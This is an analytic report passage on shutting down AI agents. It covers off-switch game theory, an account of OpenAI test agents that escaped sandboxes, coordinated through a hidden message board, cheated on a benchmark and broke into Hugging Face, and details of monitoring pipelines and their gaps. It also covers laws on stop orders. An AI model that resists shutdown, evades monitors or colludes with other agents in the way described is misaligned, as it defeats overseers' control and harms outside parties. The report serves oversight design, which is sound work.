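These calculations assume that the keyholders' problems are independent. If all three sign in through the same page and that page is down 1% of the time, the chance that nobody can order a stop rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. One convincing forged email could also fool all three. They should work different shifts and have separate ways to sign in.

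The one-key rule is wrong where a false stop could kill somebody. In the hospital, one person could remove an agent's permission to change drug doses, but switching off the heart monitor's alarms should require two people.

### Whether a model would accept a stop

The invoice agent's model has no access to the proxy's controls, but more capable agents may find ways to reach such controls. In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown. Several researchers have therefore studied when an AI system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

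*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a person and a robot. The robot's only goal is to benefit the person, but it is unsure what the person wants. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. A reliable person allows the good action and blocks the bad one:

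Act immediately: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Wait for a reliable person: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. If the person errs more often than that, the robot has a reason to bypass the switch, even though its only goal is to help.

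The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes the person can make before waiting becomes worse than acting. If the chance that the action is good rises to 99%, acting immediately is worth 9.7, and waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. Their model of human error is more realistic than a fixed rate because people err less when more is at stake. They also assume that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, use that source to learn what the person wants, and then decide.

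An AI system may avoid being shut down even by a person who never errs, if the two know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which an AI has some code for deleting files. The code is equally likely to work on the old or the new version of the computer's operating system, and either version is equally likely to be installed. Only the AI knows which version the code suits, and only the person knows which version is installed. Working code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running new code on the old system crashes it and is worth −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system and is worth −1.

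If the AI always asks first, the person's best policy is to approve only on the new system, and the average result is 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because the person can infer from being asked that the code is new. If the AI could state which kind of code it had, always asking would give an average of 2. An agent therefore has less reason to bypass operators who can see what it knows.

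Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon studied a robot that has to learn a fallible person's wishes from past choices. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), they prove that such a robot will accept supervision only if it takes account of its own uncertainty. Their later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), identifies a problem with common training methods, which make people choose between two answers even when they can't compare them. People forced to choose this way may choose differently next time, which makes them look less reliable than they are and gives the robot less reason to defer to them.

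Benavoli and colleagues would also give a shutdown order absolute priority. If a system loses 100 points for ignoring an order, it still gains by ignoring the order to complete a task worth 101. With absolute priority, the system considers the task's value only when choosing between options that obey the order. This solves the problem in their model, assuming developers can give a real system such a priority. They acknowledge that the priority is hard to teach from examples of people's preferences.

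Repeated interruptions can also teach a system to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagine a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person switches it off and carries it inside. This makes outdoor work less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a common training method called Q-learning avoids this bias in the long run, because it values each step by the best action that could follow rather than by what the robot did when interrupted. Their proof assumes that the designers have rewarded the right behaviour and that the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. Designers can't safely make either assumption about an agent that handles real payments.

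Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, is more pessimistic. He proves that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. He also argues that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences, and that a more patient agent will sacrifice more to act on it. The main assumption is that the agent cares only about the outcome, not whether it tampered with the button to get there.

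Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions that assumption. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm, so a well-meaning agent may change its mind when it receives one. An agent that respects people's wishes may also consider tampering wrong in itself. Thorstad compares it to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found but drops it when told to. Thorstad is disputing the claim that AI systems will resist shutdown during a catastrophe, and this is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorem as proof of it. The argument is less reassuring for a company that has to build a shutdown, which would need to know that its agent is as obedient as the dog.

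Thornley and others have since trained simple agents to have no preference between a short run and a long one, which removes a reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. For example, if such an agent can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one, it will choose each half the time and collect about 50 coins on average.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses the reverse approach, in which shutdown is the AI's main goal and useful work comes second. Developers put the AI in a weak sandbox inside a strong one, with an off button between the two. As long as the AI can't reach the button, it does its work. If it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, it breaks out of the weak sandbox and switches itself off. Conitzer's informal proof that this would work rests on four assumptions:

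- Any dangerous ability requires more skill than reaching the button does.
- Developers increase the AI's abilities in small steps, and test a version that can reach the button before they build a dangerous one.
- That version presses the button immediately, without doing anything else first.
- People then stop building stronger versions.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The last is especially doubtful, since a developer whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on. The AI itself can also cause false stops under this design. Conitzer warns that society might come to depend on such a system before the AI works out how to reach the button.

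### Keeping the stop out of the model's reach

A company can't yet confirm that a large model has the preferences any of these proofs require, so shutdown shouldn't depend on the model's consent. The company can still give the invoice agent its minute to finish up, but after that the proxy and the cloud platform stop the agent whether or not it has replied.

For this to work, the agent's credentials must not give it any access to the proxy's settings, the renewal service, the list of authorised keys or the log. This is easy to arrange for an agent that only pays invoices, but harder for one that administers servers or writes software, because its ordinary work could include the shutdown code. Two named people should therefore approve every change to that code, under the same rules as for a release. The company also has to consider what other agents could help the agent do, since OpenAI's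 supposedly isolated agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face.

An agent may also be able to influence the keyholders. Biyani and colleagues point out that their tests would count an agent as fully compliant if it persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown. Keyholders therefore need information that the agent can't edit. A clerk who suspects the invoice agent should check the payment service's own records and, if they look wrong, order the stop before asking the agent for an explanation.

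## Detecting trouble and deciding to stop

Before a keyholder can stop the invoice agent, somebody has to notice a problem and decide that it is serious enough to justify a shutdown. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff had several warnings and the means to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they let the agents keep running. OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report of 26 August.

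### Eight weeks of warnings

The agents worked in sandboxes, many of them without internet access, but they shared a store of software components, which became their message board. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and began writing their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden connections around that time, but the people who led the response in early July still did not know about the board.

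On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, and found agents using the store as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before, and they kept them for more than a week.

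Heavy agent traffic crashed the store on 4 July. The next day, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store with tighter access, which also wiped the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight on 8 July, and they had a new message board by that afternoon.

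ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these may be impossible, and OpenAI let some agents work on them for far longer than its products allow. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) relays the findings of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it could detect the cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's scorer never made such a check, so the attack gained them nothing.

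Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it disclosed its role. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

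At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity involving the store's accounts. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took full control of a server and created another administrator account. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. It had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's store in its own investigation. OpenAI then realised that its agents were probably the attackers, nine days after they first took data from Hugging Face.

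Stopping every copy took even longer. By 23 July, staff had reported the whole family of models shut down, but they later found one more version in use and stopped it on 29 July.

### Why the tests went on

Staff missed their clearest chance to intervene on 27 June. They had investigated the alert, found its cause and confirmed that the agents were doing something nobody had intended. A test that asks models to attack software will set off security alarms, so staff can easily see an alarm as part of the test. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

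On 5 July staff treated the store as the problem, so they repaired it and then let agents use it again. By then, the research model behind most of the later attack had trained during weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. If the responders had known what the internal team saw in May, they would have had more reason to suspect the agents.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. The agents' reasoning contained plenty that the monitors could have flagged. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised. Another stopped for a similar reason, then carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board. Some agents refused to take part, but none of them alerted a person, according to a letter to OpenAI from Casar (2026), a Democrat in the House of Representatives.

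### What lawmakers said was missing

In August, Casar and other members of Congress asked OpenAI for its logs and for the point at which it could have halted the incident, according to Casar's office. OpenAI's report gives one such point, 27 June, when staff considered a stop and decided against it. But Casar called OpenAI's reply insufficient because it did not include the logs. The reply also left out how often models had reached the internet without permission, and did not address reports that monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests. OpenAI also had not released the instructions and scoring incentives it gave the agents.

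Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Casar objected that they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, cited a newspaper report that they had data on a single week. Either way, they could not investigate the signs in May or the slow response on 19 July, which matter most for judging how OpenAI handled its warnings.

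Blumenthal also raised a more serious possibility, based on researchers' discovery of nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew by June and cut off the agents' access. If they are right, OpenAI had seen its agents take over an outsider's website before it decided on 27 June to let the test continue, though an agent's description of itself is weak evidence of who runs it.

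### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training by trial and error and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out what happens when the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary:

1. The system sends an alert to the safety, security and research teams, with a target of 30 minutes after the monitoring picks up the activity.
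2. The teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false.
3. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. They had confirmed the June alert, so they could not have shown it was false and would have had to pause the test. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, before agents read the 956 secrets. Both conclusions depend on OpenAI classing the alerts as severe. Scanning inside a research network might not qualify, and the company is still working out which behaviour belongs at which level.

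The rule can allow a longer delay than its name suggests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checking training runs at least every 30 minutes. In the worst case, an agent could therefore act for 90 minutes, with 30 before a check, 30 more before the alert and another 30 while people decide. On 11 July, agents took only 26 minutes to get data out of a Hugging Face server and share the company's credentials with one another.

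OpenAI said in August that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. When it later replayed the recorded activity through the system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, points out that nobody outside the company has published a check of that result.

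The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had studied this incident closely before the replay, and the next incident may look different. Blumenthal noted that OpenAI described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable". An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and staff did not do so in June.

In September, a model in training reached the internet through a network misconfiguration. Monitoring flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment.

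OpenAI is building a system to end a test if nobody answers an alert promptly, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. In early September the shutdown process still depended on staff, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). On 9 November the company introduced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

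### How often an alert is right

When danger is rare, most alerts are false, as with the scans for malicious model files, so a company that stops an agent at every alert will mostly stop healthy ones. Suppose one activity in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. In a million activities:

- 100 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
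- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags about 1,000 of them.

Only 95 of the 1,095 alerts, about 9%, are real. The table gives this percentage for several rates of danger, and its last column applies the stopping rule derived in the next part.

| Dangerous activities | Chance that an alert is right | Stop if the harm prevented exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 105 times the cost of a needless stop |
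| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% | 10.5 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 1.05 times |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | a tenth |

The same alert therefore deserves more attention when it comes from a risky activity. A test that tells capable models to attack software, with their usual safeguards off, belongs much nearer the bottom of the table than an agent that sorts invoices, so staff are wrong to discount an alarm because it comes from such a test.

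If a second monitor with the same accuracy flags the same activity, and the two make their mistakes independently, the chance that the activity is dangerous rises from 9% to 99%. Real warnings are seldom fully independent, but the example shows how much OpenAI lost by not combining what its teams saw in May, June and July. For each agent, a company should keep a single record of warnings that everyone on call can read.

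Checking every alert by hand quickly becomes impractical. At half an hour each, 1,095 alerts take about 550 hours to review. If a million activities happened in one day, the company would need about 68 people working eight-hour shifts just to review the alerts.

OpenAI reduces this work by checking in stages. According to NDTV Profit, the first stage uses detectors that need little computing to flag worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, and it is designed to allow some false alarms. A second model then reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and a third examines the whole case. The most sensitive training runs and the company's internal programming work skip the first stage. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

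If a second stage keeps 90% of the real alerts and only 2% of the false ones, about 106 alerts remain, of which 81% are real, and seven people can review them. But the system now misses 14 or 15 dangerous activities in a million instead of five.

OpenAI also sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity that the first detectors don't flag. If those detectors had missed five dangerous activities, the sample would catch at least one of them only about a quarter of the time. It is useful mainly for estimating how much the detectors miss.

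### When stopping is worth the cost

An alert that is wrong nine times out of ten can still justify a stop. Let p be the probability that the activity is dangerous, C the cost of a needless stop and H the harm that a stop would prevent. Stopping costs C if the activity was harmless, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. The expected gain is p × H. Stopping is right when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged:

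p > C / (C + H)

Stopping the invoice agent needlessly costs £2,000, and letting it pay a thief for four hours costs £240,000. The threshold for stopping it is therefore 2,000 / 242,000, or 0.8%. An alert with a 9% chance of being right is well above that, so the company should stop the agent.

H includes only the harm that a stop can still prevent. If the agent has already sent one large payment and has nothing left to do, stopping it achieves little, and staff should call the bank. Delay lowers H in the same way, so a team that waits for certainty may stop the agent too late to prevent much harm.

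Staff rarely know C and H precisely, but with an alert that is right 9% of the time, they only have to judge whether the harm is more than about ten times the loss from a false alarm. Stopping ExploitGym on 27 June would have lost OpenAI some computing time and delayed its research. The agents were already moving through the company's network, and a break-in at another company would plainly do far more than ten times as much damage.

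The calculation can also favour waiting. Needlessly shutting down the alarms on a hospital's heart monitor, for example, could do as much harm as the fault, so the threshold for stopping is a 50% probability of a fault. An alert that indicates a 9% probability is then a reason to send a nurse to look rather than shut the system down.

### Human, automatic and tiered stops

A person or an automated system has to apply the threshold for stopping an agent. Suppose a payment company runs invoice agents for many businesses and gets the 1,095 alerts described above. Each of the 95 faulty agents sends a thief £1,000 a minute. Reviewing an alert takes a person 30 minutes and costs £50 in working time. Ending a healthy agent's work costs £2,000, but locking its payment credential for half an hour costs £100.

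| Who stops the agent | Paid to thieves before the stop | Cost to healthy agents | Reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, while the agent keeps running | £2.85 million | None | £55,000 | £2.9 million |
| The monitor, permanently | Almost none | £2 million | None | £2 million |
| The monitor pauses it, then a person decides | Almost none | £100,000 | £55,000 | £155,000 |

(The five faulty agents that the monitor misses would cost the same in every row.)

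A tiered stop, with an automatic pause followed by a human decision, is by far the cheapest option here because the pause costs so little. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is closer to the first row, since the activity continues while staff investigate. Investigating first would be better for the payment company only if each needless pause cost more than about £2,850. Pausing a large training run may well cost more than that, but a dangerous run can also do far more harm. OpenAI should pause before investigating when the work is a test or something else that staff can easily resume.

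The table leaves out reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one real alert in five, 19 faulty agents go back to work. If each runs for another four hours, the added cost is £240,000 per agent, or £4.6 million in all, and the permanent automatic stop becomes the cheapest of the three. In this example, the tiered stop remains the cheapest only if reviewers dismiss fewer than about 8% of real alerts. Reviewers who see ten false alarms for every real one may dismiss more than that, so a paused agent should resume only if there is positive evidence for doing so, as OpenAI's rule requires for continuing. If nobody responds to the alert, the agent should stay paused.

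Automatic stops work best when they are narrow. A monitor with a faulty update could halt every agent, and an attacker could try to trigger such a halt. The payment company could let its monitor lock one agent's credential automatically, but require a person's approval to halt all agents. Waiting for that approval might be too dangerous if alerts arrived from hundreds of agents within a few minutes, so the company should decide in advance how many agents with alerts would cause the monitor to halt all agents without approval.

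OpenAI already offers programmers a narrow automatic stop, which *Misalignment monitoring* describes as a check on agents that handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. It can halt a conversation when it finds a possible problem, but it may miss problems or flag legitimate work. The agent also doesn't wait for each action to be reviewed, so it may finish a harmful step before the halt. For an irreversible action, such as a large payment, the proxy should wait for the check.

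### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. From the incidents dated 2003 to May 2026, he used 80 to develop his questions and analyzed the remaining 1,400.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident without seeing each other's answers. They first checked whether AI was central to the harm, which ruled out 187 incidents where it was not. For the remaining 1,213, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled disagreements using rules he had set beforehand, and decided the hard cases involving agents or physical harm himself.

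Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents (80%). Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, which was too late to count as a stop.

Only 32 of the 241 stops that did occur were technical cut-offs. In the others, a company withdrew its system, a platform cut it off, or a court or government agency intervened. Microsoft, for instance, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages.

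Perez judged that a stop had been possible in all 972 incidents where none occurred. In 340 of them, somebody could have used an existing switch or legal power but didn't. The other 632 lacked either the technical means to stop the system or the legal or institutional authority to use existing means.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
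| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational, such as false or biased content | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

As with physical harm, the technical means to stop the system were missing in most cases involving agents (30 of 35), although 23 of those 30 were vehicles or robots and only six were software. The overall finding that authority is usually the problem may therefore not apply to a company with an invoice agent, which probably has the authority to stop its own agent but may never have built a way to do it.

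People stopped agents in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for simpler systems. Perez found only two cases in the database of a system resisting being stopped, one of them a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer. However, the data end before the attack on Hugging Face, and older systems had little ability to resist.

### How far to trust the figures

The database contains only reported incidents, so it is a poor guide to how often stops succeed. If a clerk halts an agent before it does any damage, probably nobody will report it. About 80% of recorded incidents had no stop, but the share of all faults that had no stop is unknown and could be much lower.

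In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system. They would often have agreed by chance, because most incidents had no stop. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% of incidents. Perez points out that kappa can understate agreement when one answer is so common. On whether a stop had been possible, the models agreed in only 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32.

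The models could agree and still be wrong, since models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed five. He had chosen difficult and serious cases, so the error rate for the rest is probably lower, but he did not measure it.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is the least reliable result. Perez has no figure for how well the models agreed on it. He also decided in advance to count deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, although reliable technical screening for them doesn't exist either. Classifying them differently would make the legal gap much smaller. The 80% figure is more reliable, because resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise it to about 86%.

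### When people leave a stop unused

A way to stop the system existed but went unused in 340 incidents, 35% of those in which nobody stopped it. Perez's count includes legal powers that an agency or court could have used, not only shutdown controls, and it was hard to distinguish an unused stop from a missing one. Still, the share is large enough that a company should not assume its staff will use a stop just because it exists.

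The escalator death near Boston suggests that indifference is only part of the explanation. Two riders briefly tried to pull the man free, and somebody called for help after about twenty minutes, but no rider pressed the stop button. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. People often want to help, but they may not think of the stop button, may not feel entitled to use it, or may expect somebody else to act.

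Trained staff can hesitate too. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders were on duty, knew where the activity came from and could have had the test stopped, but they had no rule that made stopping the default. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

The payment company can put most of its rule on a card beside each reviewer's screen. When an alert arrives, the proxy locks the agent's credential. The named reviewer has 30 minutes to find positive evidence that the alert is false, using records that the agent can't edit. Without that evidence, the credential stays locked and the reviewer calls the next person on the list. Stopping a healthy agent under this rule costs the company £2,000, but the reviewer should not have to apologise, because staff who expect blame for false alarms will wait for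 certainty before they act.

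## What laws and company policies require

The payment company chose its own rule for stopping agents. The law can separately require such a company, or the developer of the model it uses, to check a system before release, to be able to stop it, and to stop it when an authority orders it. A developer that only has to check its model may release a well-tested one that nobody can stop quickly. If the only duty is to obey stop orders, the developer may receive an order that it has no precise way to carry out. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic could exclude foreign nationals from Fable 5 only by cutting off everyone.

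The main European and American rules cover the three duties unevenly:

| Rule | Check before release | Be able to stop | Obey an order to stop | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | In stages (see below) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, for the most capable | No | Yes | Orders possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14,409 | Voluntary | No | No | Since June 2026 |
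| US export controls | No | No | Yes, as in June 2026 | Now |
| California's SB 53 | Developers must publish their risk assessments | No | No | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | No | No | From January 2027 |

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain binding requirements for stopping AI systems. He counted a requirement if it let a public authority order a stop, obliged a company to carry one out, or made developers build systems that can be stopped. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations on AI services, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law.

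Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The others provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it. In California, for example, a developer has 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The system keeps running for every other customer.

The figure of seven in forty slightly understates how much the law covers. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would raise the share from 18% to 25%. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards and company policies, most of which could not bind anyone. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as a Texas rule that requires officials to suspend or restrict driverless vehicles that are unsafe to operate.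 A company can therefore receive a stop order under a law that was not written for AI, as Anthropic did.

### The European Union

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act is the clearest legal duty to build a way to stop an AI system. It covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must let the people overseeing the system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and no public authority has the power to trigger the stop. An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk, so this article would not require its provider to give the owner a way to stop it.

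Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer (the organisation using a high-risk system) to suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. Perez objects that the provider writes those instructions and the deployer has no independent way to find the risks. For example, a hospital that notices its monitor is missing alarms can't inspect the model to find out why.

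National authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, within at most 15 working days. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, within ten if somebody has died, and within two for the most widespread or disruptive cases. These deadlines suit an investigation but are far too long for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that a halted system has actually stopped.

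The legal duty can also fall on a company that doesn't control the model. If an employer puts its own name on a high-risk hiring system, it normally becomes the provider and must provide a way to stop the system, even though the original developer may still run the model. The developer must then give the employer information and reasonable technical access, but the Act intends this help for proving compliance and doesn't mention emergencies. The employer's contract should require the developer to stop the model on request.

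Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion. The power covers models on the market, so it probably would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them.

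Developers can also sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Under Measure 4.2, signatories commit to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they cannot determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code's list of these risks includes losing the ability to shut a model down, but each company judges whether its own model's risks are acceptable.

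The Commission's power under Article 93 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the commentator Goryachev reminds companies that build agents on other firms' models. The Act's original timetable set the same date for Article 14 and most other high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A deployer should confirm the date for its system before relying on Article 14 to require a stop button.

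### Korea, Vietnam and China

Under Korea's older act, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build such a shutdown, so an official may order someone to activate one that doesn't exist. Under the newer act, in force since January 2026, a minister can order a company to end a violation once there has been an investigation.

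Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. Perez considers this the most complete national arrangement he found. China's rules mostly concern illegal content, but a regulation that took effect in July 2026 requires providers of human-like chatbots to limit or stop the service when they discover a major security threat, and store the records.

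### The United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 about a week before the government acted against Fable 5. It directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a leading model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The relevant section expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, and the order doesn't establish who could halt a model after release.

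Developers had already agreed to some government testing. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and by May 2026 its successor had similar arrangements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 was part of this voluntary cooperation. In September the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump that recommends internal controls and outside audits. The accord is also voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Perez found nothing in it about halting a system.

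The state laws focus on disclosure. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the recipient of a report any power to stop the model or requires the recipient to have the expertise to judge the report.

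California nearly adopted a broader law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model's training, the model itself and every derivative they controlled. They would have had to state in advance when they would order a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Some operators of computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to Perez, no law now in force covers the servers that agents run on, the processors or the power supply.

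### Two bills in Congress

Members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) deals only with stopping AI systems. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, and its section 8 would create emergency orders.

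| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened: interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from certain kinds of incident |
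| What the order can stop | The running model, or access for some or all users | Development, release or internal use, in whole or in part |
| Duration | No limit stated | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Review | A request to the Secretary within 48 hours, with an answer in five days; an appeals court within 60 days | A hearing in the department; a court only after a final order, except on constitutional questions |
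| Duty to be able to stop | Yes | None stated |
| Highest penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison if deliberate |

The two bills have complementary strengths, and a good law would combine them. Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer that gets an order must confirm that it has complied, and the department must then check this by inspection or audit. But the bill has no procedure for deciding when the model may run again. A FRONTIER order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's application to lift the order.

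Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might wait 40 days for ordinary court review, which requires a final order. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has another 30 to decide. If the Secretary never issues a final order, the first order lapses by day 45 without that review. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so a similar withdrawal could begin and end before any judge considered the evidence. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could go to court immediately, but the model would normally stay off while the company waited for a ruling.

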